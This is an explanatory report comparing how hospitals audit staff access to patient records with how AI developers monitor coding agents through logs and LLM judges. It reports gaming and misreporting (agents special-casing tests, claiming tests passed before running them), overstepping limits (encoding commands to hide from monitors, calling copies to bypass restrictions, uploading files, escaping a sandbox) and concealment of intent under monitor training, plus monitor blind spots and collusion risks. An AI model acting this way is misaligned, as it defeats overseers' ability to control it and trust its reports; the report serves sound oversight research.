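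The EU AI Act separates logging from review in much the same way as the US hospital rules. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Companies that use these systems must also monitor them according to the supplier's instructions, and suppliers must collect and analyse data on how they perform after sale. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

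The monitoring duties require more than keeping a log, but they set no minimum share of traces that anyone must read. A company might monitor error rates and customer complaints without opening any traces. Many agents would also fall outside these rules. For example, a coding agent that repairs tests for a software company would not normally count as high-risk, even if it had access to the company's passwords.

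## How do hospitals pick out suspicious accesses, and how often are they right?

Hospital software narrows millions of log entries to a short list using one or more of four methods. It can apply fixed rules, drop accesses that have a recorded explanation, look for unusual activity, or imitate the past decisions of privacy officers. Each method needs different data and makes different mistakes.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
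|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Log, plus names, addresses and departments | A flag when a rule matches | An unrelated patient with the same surname | A former partner with a different surname and address |
| Explanation-based filtering | Log, plus appointments, orders and other clinical data | The accesses with no recorded reason | A nurse whose work with the patient nobody recorded | Snooping on a patient the employee's own team treats |
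| Anomaly detection | Often the log alone | A score for how unusual an access is | A rare but legitimate task | Snooping that looks like routine work |
| Trained classifier | Log, plus past accesses that privacy officers judged | A score for how closely an access resembles past violations | A proper access that resembles a violation | A kind of snooping that officers never labelled |

### Fixed rules

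A rule tells the software to flag any access where the employee and the patient have something in common, such as a surname. Vanderbilt's four rules worked this way. A privacy officer can see at once why a rule flagged an access, and a hospital can start using rules without any examples of past misuse.

The rules are guesses about whom employees snoop on. Hedda's thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, notes that many healthcare organisations used them although nobody had evaluated them empirically. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2017) did part of that evaluation in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*. They took 8 million accesses from one week and checked whether five simple reasons could explain the ones that rules marked as high-risk. The reasons explained 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses,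 and most of those were presumably false alarms. The rest were not necessarily violations, because an employee can have a good reason that the data don't show. The study also doesn't show how much snooping the rules missed.

### How many flags are real?

The precision of a set of flags depends on the base rate (b), the recall (r) and the false-flag rate (f), which is the share of proper accesses that the software flags by mistake:

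precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all accesses that are improper and flagged. The denominator is the share of all accesses that the software flagged, whether improper or proper.

Vanderbilt's rules raised about 461 alerts a day from 192,000 accesses. Nobody knows what share of these accesses is improper. If it were 1 in 10,000, there would be about 19 improper accesses a day. If the rules caught half of those, about 10 alerts would be correct and the other 451 would be false, giving a false-flag rate of 0.24% and a precision of about 2%. A privacy officer would have to review 48 alerts, on average, to find one violation.

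The rules would leave 99.8% of proper accesses alone, but proper accesses are so numerous that the remaining 0.2% produce nearly all the alerts. Even if the rules caught every improper access and still raised 461 alerts, 96% of the alerts would be false.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Assumed base rate | Improper accesses a day | Caught, at 50% recall | Precision of 461 alerts |
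|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 192 | 96 | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.2% |

Privacy offices report that a much higher share of the cases they investigate are violations. The University of Rochester Medical Center (URMC) uses Protenus, a commercial monitoring tool. URMC's *Just Culture or Just Accountability* (2024) reports that its privacy office analysed 4,859 cases in five years and found that 30% were violations. At Johns Hopkins, 20 to 40 investigations a month yielded about eight violations, or 20% to 40% of cases.

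These figures are for cases, and a hospital may discard many raw alerts before it opens a case. In the Vanderbilt example, false alerts would have to fall from 451 a day to about 22 for 30% of alerts to be real violations. Software or staff could reduce false alerts that much by dropping the weaker alerts, but they would probably drop some real violations too.

The true base rate may also be higher than 1 in 10,000, especially if a hospital counts minor violations. An earlier Rochester newsletter, *Protenus* (2021), lists employees' access to their own records as one category of case, alongside access to the records of family members, coworkers and VIPs. Rochester also forbids employees to look up a friend's birthday or address in the records system. Employees probably do that far more often than they sell patients' details.

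### Dropping accesses that have an explanation

Fabbri and LeFevre instead looked for evidence that an access was legitimate. Their software starts with the patient in a log entry and follows links through the hospital's database until it reaches the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If Bob had an appointment with Dr. Mike, a longer chain could link Bob to Dr. Dave through the department where both doctors work. Alice's appointment with another doctor would not by itself explain Dr. Dave's access, because it doesn't link her to him.

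Each type of chain is a template that the software can apply to the whole log. To find templates, the software builds chains one link at a time and keeps those that explain enough accesses to meet a threshold. Adding a link never increases the number of accesses a chain explains, so the software can abandon a chain as soon as it falls below the threshold. An administrator can review the suggested templates before applying them.

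Hospital databases leave out many working relationships. At Michigan, an appointment typically named the doctor but not the nurse, and the two had different department codes because of their job titles. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred teams from the log by connecting employees who opened the same patients' records. A record opened by n employees adds 1/n² to the connection strength between each pair. A record opened by only two employees adds 1/4, while a celebrity's record opened by 50 adds only 1/2,500 per pair. A clustering program then grouped strongly connected employees and found real teams, including the cancer center and the psychiatric service.

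The templates explained over 94% of about 4.5 million accesses in one week. That leaves up to 270,000 unexplained, or about 39,000 a day, which is still far too many to investigate. The filter is more practical when applied to alerts that rules have already generated. If it removed 16% to 43% of Vanderbilt's 461 alerts, in line with what Hedda and colleagues found, between 263 and 387 would remain. Precision in the example above would rise from about 2% to between 2.5% and 3.7%, provided the filter removed no real violations.

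Filtering out accesses that have an explanation could well remove some real snooping. An explanation shows that the employee had a connection to the patient, but not that the employee needed the record that day. One of the templates explains an access by the same employee's earlier access to the same record, so if a nurse snooped in a record twice, the first access would explain the second. A hospital could drop that template, but it would be harder to catch a nurse who snoops on a coworker being treated on the nurse's own ward, because the database would show a genuine connection.

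The 94% figure therefore does not measure accuracy. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, 2013) point out that Fabbri and LeFevre did not use accesses that a hospital had labelled as proper or improper. Without such labels, nobody could measure how much real misuse the method would catch.

Fabbri also had a commercial interest in the method. *System for Explanation-Based Auditing of Medical Records Data* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) is a patent application for it, with the University of Michigan as the owner. In a chart in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), Fabbri advertises that a product from the company Maize Analytics filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. Fabbri also co-authored the 2017 study of rules, and its finding that many rule-based flags have a simple explanation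 favors the company's approach. This is a good reason to want a test by people with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make either result wrong.

### Looking for unusual accesses

Anomaly detection software finds what is common in the log and scores entries by how far they depart from it, so it needs neither rules nor past cases. *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy in Electronic Patient Record* (Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to 1,007,727 log entries covering 18 months at a specialist hospital in Liverpool. It used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around one point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbors. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher score means the point is isolated.

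Boddy and colleagues calculated separate scores for the employee, the patient, the device and the "routine", meaning the combination of functions the employee used in the record. They averaged the four scores for each entry and treated anything above 2 as an anomaly. This marked 145 entries, or 0.014% of the log.

We can learn almost nothing about misuse from the figure of 145, because the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, had no names or job roles, and did not know which accesses were improper. They acknowledge that an outlier isn't necessarily malicious.

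The highest-scoring entry averaged 4.14, almost entirely because of a routine score of 13.3. The employee had used a rare combination of functions that included maternity and admissions data, but the scores for employee, patient and device were all close to 1. Nine of the ten highest-scoring entries ranked high because of an unusual routine. Averaging also hides problems, because if three of the scores are about 1, the fourth has to exceed 5 before the average passes 2. A nurse who opened a coworker's record and looked at ordinary lab results would probably score about 1 on all four.

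Anomaly detection can easily flag a proper access because it is unusual, as when a specialist from another department helps with a rare disease. If many employees improperly look up their coworkers, the software will treat this as normal and can miss it. Anomaly detection should work better for bulk misuse like the Florida scheme.

Some later studies use anomalies as training labels, which makes the results look stronger than they are. In *Securing electronic health records against insider-threats*, Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data from a UK hospital. Each record summarised the activity of one user, patient, device or routine, and an anomaly detector supplied the labels. The researchers checked the anomalies against the underlying data, but the labels did not come from findings of misconduct, so the classifiers learned to predict which records the detector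 would label as unusual.

The best classifier that Hurst and colleagues tested found 48 of the 107 anomalies among 5,754 test records (45% recall) and raised one false alarm (98% precision). Its accuracy was 99%, but labeling every record normal would have been 98.1% accurate because anomalies were so rare. Hurst and colleagues report the recall and precision figures the other way round, apparently by mistake. Their results for the three classifiers they tested are consistent with one another only if the test set held 107 anomalies.

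### Learning from privacy officers

Classifiers can also learn from accesses that privacy or security officers have investigated and judged, which ties the flags to actual policy violations. The best-known studies used data from two Boston hospitals. Officers labelled some accesses as proper or improper, and the researchers described each access with features such as whether the employee was a physician, whether the patient had visited a clinic that week and whether the two shared a surname. A model then learned which combinations of features went with violations and scored each new access, so officers could start with the highest scores.

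Researchers usually summarise such models by their AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen improper access above a randomly chosen proper one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Anomaly and signature filtering improve classifier performance for detection of suspicious access to EHRs* (Kim, Grillo and colleagues, 2011) used clustering and rules to pick out informative accesses before training. The AUC was 0.998 with this filter and 0.960 without it, but the two figures come from different sets of accesses, and the filter may have selected ones that were easier to tell apart.

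Menon and colleagues added collaborative filtering, the technique that websites use to predict how a customer will rate a film from the ratings of similar customers. In their model, the "rating" is how suspicious it is for a particular employee to open a particular patient's record:

score = f(w·x + α·β + γ + δ + μ)

Here x holds the features of the access and w their weights. The model learns a list of numbers for the employee (α) and another for the patient (β), and their product represents the interaction between the two. γ and δ are the employee's and the patient's general tendencies to be involved in violations, μ is the overall level, and f converts the total into a score. The patient terms are useful because a record that has attracted snoopers before may attract more.

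The raw data were 34.1 million accesses from six months of 2009. Officers had labelled 1,504 of these, and the labelled set had about one violation for every seven proper accesses. Logistic regression, a standard method, reached an AUC of 0.969, and the best version of collaborative filtering reached 0.992. With the threshold set so strictly that every flag was correct, collaborative filtering found nearly twice as many violations as logistic regression. The model also revealed patterns that officers could use directly, such as that the records of patients who had been dead for more than a year were especially likely to be accessed improperly.

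These classifiers found real misconduct. Menon and colleagues report that the hospital system investigated employees based on an earlier model's predictions and sanctioned some of them. But the scores from the labelled sample don't apply to a whole log, where violations are much rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of proper accesses. In a sample with one violation for every seven proper accesses, 73% of its flags would be right, compared with 0.2% in a log where 1 access in 10,000 is improper. At Vanderbilt's volume, it would raise about 9,600 false alerts a day, roughly 20 times as many as the rules did.

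A hospital could set a much stricter threshold, but the Boston sample, with only about 1,300 proper accesses, is too small to show how well that would work. Even if those accesses were a random sample and a classifier flagged none of them, it could still wrongly flag about 0.2% of all proper accesses. At Vanderbilt, that would be more than 400 false alerts a day, about as many as simple rules produce.

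### What the labels leave out

The sample wasn't random either. Menon and colleagues found that officers tended to label conspicuous cases. The officers had picked out suspicious employees and then sampled their accesses, so each employee's accesses in the data were either all violations or all proper. In practice, most of a snooper's accesses are presumably proper ones made in the course of their job. A model trained on employees' identities could have scored almost perfectly by memorising names, so the researchers removed the identities and kept only broad groups of employees and patients. If the same employee's accesses appeared in both the training and test data, patterns tied to that person's job and habits may still have improved the model's score.

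More generally, when officers label only flagged accesses, a classifier's measured recall can overstate the share of violations it finds. Suppose there are 20 improper accesses in a day, and the rules flag ten of them. Officers investigate the flags, and a classifier trained and tested on their decisions finds nine of the ten. Its measured recall is 90%, but it has found only 45% of the day's violations. Officers never review the other ten, which might be employees looking up former partners. If the hospital then trains the classifier to treat all unflagged accesses as proper, it will learn that looking up a former partner is normal.

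Officers could find what the rules miss by investigating a random sample of unflagged accesses, but the sample would have to be very large. In the Vanderbilt example, about 1 unflagged access in 20,000 would be improper, so officers would have to investigate 60,000 to expect to find three. In Boston, labelling cases required phone calls, emails, interviews with supervisors and searches of several record systems, and officers generally couldn't examine more than a few hundred cases in a review period.

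It takes less work to check whether the software would have flagged violations that came to light in some other way, such as through a patient's complaint. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) did something similar in *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, testing two classifiers on 58 accesses that the hospitals' ordinary investigations had separately confirmed as improper. The classifiers caught 76% and 79% of them. These results are more informative about recall than any of the AUC figures. But 58 cases are few, and the percentages are probably still too favorable because ordinary investigations also tend to find the conspicuous cases.

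### Newer methods and language models

Newer algorithms haven't solved the shortage of labelled cases, and several studies avoid it by using artificial data. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to compress each access into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds ordinary accesses well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93. But the access logs were synthetic, so the result depends on how realistically the researchers simulated normal work and misuse. They also note that tests on real audit logs are rare.

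Other simulations give quite different results. A review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, found 18 relevant studies among 130 articles and tried common algorithms on simulated logs. The best precision for detecting anomalies was 0.655, and a different algorithm had the best recall, 0.977. For detecting malicious access, some algorithms had perfect precision. A hospital can't tell from these figures which product would work on its own log. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) criticises the early research on real logs for mostly covering single providers, including little context and lacking validated measures of success.

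Language models could help with the lack of context because they can combine several kinds of evidence and explain their verdicts. *Audit-LLM* (2024) uses a group of language-model agents to judge general workplace logs. The agents check evidence such as an employee's log-on frequency, website visits and downloads, then give a verdict with reasons. In one example, they give a verdict of malicious, citing frequent log-ons, an email expressing dissatisfaction and the download of an executable file. A privacy officer would find this explanation easier to check than an anomaly score of 4.14.

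The example also shows that a language model can mistake unusual behavior for misconduct, since a disgruntled employee may have a good reason to download a program. *Audit-LLM* doesn't cover patient records, where the missing information is often specific. For example, a language model, like a privacy officer, would need the staffing roster to tell whether a nurse was covering a shift on another ward.

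## How well do automated reviewers find misbehavior in agent logs?

Hospital software usually scores a few facts about each access, while an LLM judge reads the agent's trace. The operator gives the judge the trace, a description of what counts as misbehavior and an answer format, and the judge returns a verdict, often with reasons. If a coding agent opened a credentials file while repairing a test, the judge could check whether the repair needed a password and whether the agent later used one.

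Operators also decide how much the judge reads at once. Apollo Research, which is building a monitoring tool for coding agents, describes in *From Research to Product* having the judge read a whole run and score its severity from 1 to 10. The alternative is a yes-or-no answer about each action as it happens. Whole-run scoring suits after-the-fact review because the judge can see how the run turned out, and a scale lets people start with the worst cases.

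Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can detect misbehavior that nobody described in advance. Once it can read every trace, the main limits are how much misbehavior it misses and how many false flags it sends to people, rather than how many traces get reviewed.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

The largest published example is OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. In March 2026 the company said the monitor covered more than 99.9% of their traffic, and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. The reviewer at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models. It read everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The monitor reviewed actions after they happened, but SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check them beforehand.

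The monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden goal.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. If OpenAI's total was 20 million runs, the monitor raised one such alert for every 20,000 runs, while Vanderbilt's rules raised one for every 400 accesses. Such a low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts alone.

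The monitor found real misbehavior. Some agents had hidden their commands from monitors by encoding them, some had called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and some had tried to upload files to the public internet.

The record of no top-level alerts covers only the months before March 2026. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation tested hacking skills, not ordinary coding work, but the incident shows how quickly a record of no serious incidents can go out of date. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

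### Agreement with employees is not recall

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor misses little is that it flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

Suppose 100 runs contain misbehavior. It is obvious in 20 of them, such as deleting a colleague's files, and quiet in the other 80, such as reading a password file for no reason. Employees report ten of the obvious cases. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and 20 of the quiet ones. It has then flagged every case employees reported and 30 they didn't, which is the pattern OpenAI described, but its recall is only 40%.

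The overlap would be a fair estimate of recall if employees reported a random sample of all misbehavior. Even then, if employees had reported only ten cases and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true recall could be as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Boxwala and colleagues' hospital test had a similar sampling problem, because its 58 confirmed violations came from ordinary investigations.

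Testers can get a better estimate by planting misbehavior and counting how much of it the monitor finds. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes how the company inserts failures into real traces from coding agents. The failures come from a library of more than 40 types, some based on real incidents and others on theoretical concerns such as scheming. Testers know most of the right answers because they inserted the failures themselves, but the original traces may also contain misbehavior that nobody noticed. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of failure in the library.

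According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on artificial attacks, but a flag from the monitor is only the first stage of detection. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how often the attacks reach a person. Later filters can discard correct flags. In a hypothetical example, if the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of what they receive, the whole process catches 54% of attacks. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of attacks that each stage detects or passes on, and the time between an attack and its detection.

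OpenAI has since added more stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Extra stages should reduce the false alarms that people have to read, but each could also filter out a real case. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic. The audits could reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to simulate, provided they include runs the monitor didn't flag.

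### Coding tasks where every pass is a cheat

Ghosh avoided the problem of unknown misses by using tasks on which an agent can succeed only by cheating. The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that alters ordinary programming problems so that no correct solution can pass the visible tests. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 for 2 + 2 when the task is to write a function that adds two numbers. An agent that follows the task description will fail, so one that passes must have done something like adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. In another version, two tests contradict each other, and no model passed those tasks.

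Nobody has to decide case by case whether a pass was honest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Another nine cheats came from runs whose instructions mentioned a reviewer, making 55 cheats to test detectors on. All 55 were special cases like the one for 2 + 2. The 202 honest runs were passes on the unaltered tasks.

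Ghosh gave the same runs to several detectors, including a set of fixed rules and an LLM judge, Sonnet 5.5. The rules looked for signs of misbehavior such as edited test files, attempts to use the network and test values copied into the solution.

| Detector | Cheats caught, of 55 | Honest runs flagged, of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, full record | 55 | 5 |
| LLM judge, agent's final report only | 55 | 5 |
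| LLM judge, final report and list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Fixed rules | 27 | 5 |
| Keyword search of the full record | 13 | 10 |

The judge caught all 11 cheats in a comparison with the rules, which caught one. The comparison was set up to test Ghosh's prediction that the rules would catch cheats that the judge missed. The rules could find a special case only if the agent had copied a value from the test. For example, they missed code that returned a fixed answer whenever every input was zero, which the judge could detect by reading it.

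The judge did just as well with only the final report because the agent admitted the special case in all 55 runs when Ghosh asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 runs without being asked. Operators can therefore learn a lot by asking agents to describe what they did, at least while agents answer honestly. The judge also caught the 140 scripted cheats Ghosh wrote, some of them disguised with encoded text, and flagged none of 20 harmless decoys.

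This is a very good result on an easy kind of case. Because the test included only 55 cheats, the judge's true recall could be as low as 93%, and the result covers only short tasks with one type of cheat. In a later pilot, the judge missed all five runs, out of 40, in which the agent wrote a report saying the tests had passed before it had run them. The agent corrected all five reports before finishing, so they did no harm. The judge also sometimes misquoted the transcript, so anyone acting on its explanation should check the quotations against the log.

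### Most flags would still be false

In the experiment, 55 of the judge's 60 flags on the full record (92%) were correct, but the tasks were designed to produce cheating. The judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 202 honest runs, about 2.5%. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, the judge would raise one correct flag and about 25 false ones per 1,000 runs. Under the precision formula used for hospitals, only about 4% of its flags would then be correct. For the fixed rules, which miss half the cheats, the figure would be about 2%.

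The 4% is uncertain because the false-flag rate was measured on only 202 honest runs. The true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%, which would put precision between about 2% and 9%.

The judge's five false flags all marked real behavior. In three runs, one of the supposedly unaltered tasks had a defect, and the agent changed its code to pass a test that contradicted the task description. In the other two, the agent tried to install numpy, a common software library, in an environment with no network access. The rules' five false flags were also all real attempts to use the network. None of this did damage, but an operator might want to know about some of it, much as a hospital might want to know that employees look up their own records.

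Such flags are also fairly quick to clear, because the trace usually shows that the agent was only installing numpy. At five minutes each, reviewing the 26 flags from 1,000 runs would take a little over two hours. An operator could shorten the list by telling the judge not to flag software installations, but the judge would then miss harmful ones too.

### The cost of reading every action

A judge that reads everything can be expensive to run, especially if it rereads the earlier part of the trace each time the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues tested how much less misbehavior a judge catches when it reads selectively. They replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents use a browser, files, a command line and a chat tool. Some of the simulated coworkers in the chat press the agent to do something unsafe.

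A set of cheap rules picks the actions that the judge will examine. Some rules look at one action, such as a risky command, and others at a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending data out. The same language model that served as the judge also revised the rules and the judge's instructions after seeing their mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised this score:

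score = detection rate − false-flag rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ original token cost)

Language model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text. Under this formula, halving the original cost counted the same as raising detection by five percentage points. The final test used 81 harmful and 68 safe runs, on tasks that were not part of the tuning.

| | Every action | Selected actions, before tuning | Selected actions, after tuning |
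|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

After tuning, selective reading found 59 harmful runs, compared with 66 for full reading, and used less than a third of the tokens. An operator limited to an average of 14,600 tokens per run could instead read a random 31% of runs in full. If full reading caught harmful runs at the same rate as before, this would find about 25% of them, so reading a little of every run finds far more for the same number of tokens.

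Full reading caught ten harmful runs that selective reading missed. In five, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the misbehavior. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the benchmark had logged by element number, without the button's text, so no rule could have detected what the agent clicked. In the other five, the judge examined the relevant actions but rated them too mildly to flag the run.

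The detection figures also include refusals by the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Safety guardrails sometimes rejected a request to review a trace because the trace contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. In one case, removing the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots stopped the refusal. Of the 59 detections with selective reading, 14 rested only on refusals. Without refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for selective reading and 64.2% for full reading. An operator who treated refusals as clean results would miss many of the worst runs, so it is safer to have a person review the refused traces.

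This judge examines each action before the agent carries it out, so the study provides evidence about cost and recall but not about how well review works afterwards. A judge that reads the finished trace might do better because it can see the consequences. But Zhang and colleagues kept only runs where two automatic labels agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases a real reviewer would face. False flags were also unpredictable. The tuned system flagged 24% of the safe runs in a separate validation set.

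### Longer traces

Ghosh's agents had at most 30 turns, and Zhang and colleagues' judge made about eight audits per run when it read everything. Real agents may make hundreds of tool calls, and errors add up if the judge rules on each call separately. The judge flagged 11.8% of safe runs over about eight audits each, or roughly 1.5% per audit. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 95% of harmless runs with 200 actions. In practice the mistakes probably cluster in certain runs, but an operator still can't assume that a false-flag rate measured on short runs will hold for long ones.

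Scoring the whole trace once avoids this accumulation, but the judge has to detect one bad action among hundreds. There is little evidence on how well judges do that. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, tests whether they can detect misbehavior, but not whether they can find the responsible step in a long trace. It attributes this gap to a shortage of reliably labeled data, which also held back the hospital research. It also reports that judges given extra training on examples of misbehavior failed in systematic ways on new cases.

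METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) using measured performance to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. For that purpose, the test traces would have to be about as long as those the agent produces at work.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A judge can read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and the reasoning can help a great deal. Ghosh reports that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper, also found that reading the reasoning worked better in practical settings.

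Ghosh's judge caught every cheat without seeing any reasoning text, because the cheating was visible in the code. Reasoning text should be more useful when the action is ambiguous, such as when an agent opens a credentials file.

But agents can leave things out of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where the model needed the written reasoning, but a monitor still couldn't learn from it what had influenced the model. These cases are exceptions to the argument that a model has to write out its steps on a hard enough task, and so can't act on a plan without revealing it. The experiments covered only harmless behavior, so they don't show how often this would happen with misbehavior. Reasoning can also mislead. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring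 could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

Developers can accidentally make misbehavior harder to detect. When Baker and colleagues trained a model too heavily against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intent.

Newer models also appear to be getting harder to monitor in general. The evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, described in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and from reporting on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the reasoning of more intelligent models to be less useful to monitors, though it bases this on indirect measures, such as how well a model can work without written reasoning. Recall figures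 from 2025 may therefore be too high for the agents that companies use now.

### When the reviewer is the same kind of model

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own models. It proposes six claims about monitoring for independent evaluators to test, including that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they can be trusted. OpenAI's 99.9% figure supports the claim about coverage, and evaluators can test the claim about detection by planting misbehavior. Neither the figure nor such a test settles whether the monitors can be trusted, because a monitor might be able to recognise misbehavior and still not report it.

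Critics of OpenAI's monitor raised this problem when the company announced the monitor. They argued that if a model began to scheme, a copy of it might deliberately not report the scheming, and that monitoring is needed precisely because nobody yet trusts these models. A researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He argued that the strongest models should still do most of the reviewing, and said that several monitors read every run, including some based on older models. He added that the misbehavior OpenAI sees comes mostly from agents that go too far in trying to complete the task or appear to complete it.

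This is a reasonable answer for the misbehavior OpenAI has found. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task has no obvious reason to protect another agent, and a weaker reviewer would probably miss more. Ghosh's evidence is consistent with this, since Sonnet 5.5 committed 47 of the 55 cheats and, as the judge, caught every one.

But OpenAI's answer is partly circular, because its evidence that its agents don't scheme comes largely from the monitors whose trustworthiness is in question. Older models are also only a partial safeguard, since a company's successive models may share training data and faults. OpenAI also expected that an agent planning to evade the monitor would reveal the plan in its reasoning, because the company's models seemed unable to control what they wrote there. By November, OpenAI had reported that some kinds of training can increase that control.

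A judge can also miss misbehavior without trying to hide it. If training has taught a model that special-casing a test is acceptable, the model may do this as an agent and overlook it as a judge. Using a judge from another developer would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but it would also expose the company's traces to that developer. To find out whether it needs an outside judge, an operator could plant the same failures in traces from several models and compare how many each judge misses. If the in-house judge missed more of the failures in its own model's traces than an outside judge of similar ability did, the operator would have good reason to use the outside one.

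## Which entries should be checked when reviewers are few?

A hospital that gets 461 alerts a day but has time to investigate only 50 can choose them at random, choose the ones most likely to be violations, or mix the two. Random checks can reach every employee and show how common misbehavior is, but they catch very little of it. Risk-based checks catch far more, though only the kinds that somebody thought to look for.

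At Vanderbilt's volumes, checking alerts finds far more violations than checking random entries. In the earlier example, 1 access in 10,000 is improper and the rules flag half of those. Checking 50 random entries a day would find about one violation every 200 working days, while checking 50 alerts a day would find about one a day.

### The chance of catching someone

People who misbehave repeatedly give reviewers several chances to catch them. If reviewers check a share r of entries and recognise a share s of the violations they check, someone who commits k violations is caught at least once with probability

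1 − (1 − rs)^k

Each violation goes unnoticed with probability 1 − rs, so all k go unnoticed with probability (1 − rs)^k.

Suppose reviewers recognise every violation they check (s = 1). If they check 50 random accesses out of 192,000 a day, an employee who opens 100 records improperly has about a 2.6% chance of being caught. Raising that chance to 50% would take more than 1,300 random checks a day. If reviewers instead check 50 of 461 alerts, an employee who triggers ten alerts has a 68% chance of being caught, or 57% if reviewers recognise three quarters of violations.

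This method never catches an employee who triggers no alert, such as the one who looked up a former partner in the earlier example, because r is zero however large k is.

The formula treats each violation as having an independent chance of detection, so it can overestimate how often repeat offenders are caught. A nurse who works on the patient's ward may have the same plausible excuse every time, and an officer who accepts it once will probably accept it again.

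The chance of catching someone also depends on how many alerts the rules produce. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, counted more than 30,000 alerts per workday at Vanderbilt, among about 1.8 million accesses. Checking fifty of those alerts would catch the employee with ten alerts less than 2% of the time. A hospital with rules like these would gain much more from better rules than from a few more checks.

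### Mixing random and targeted checks

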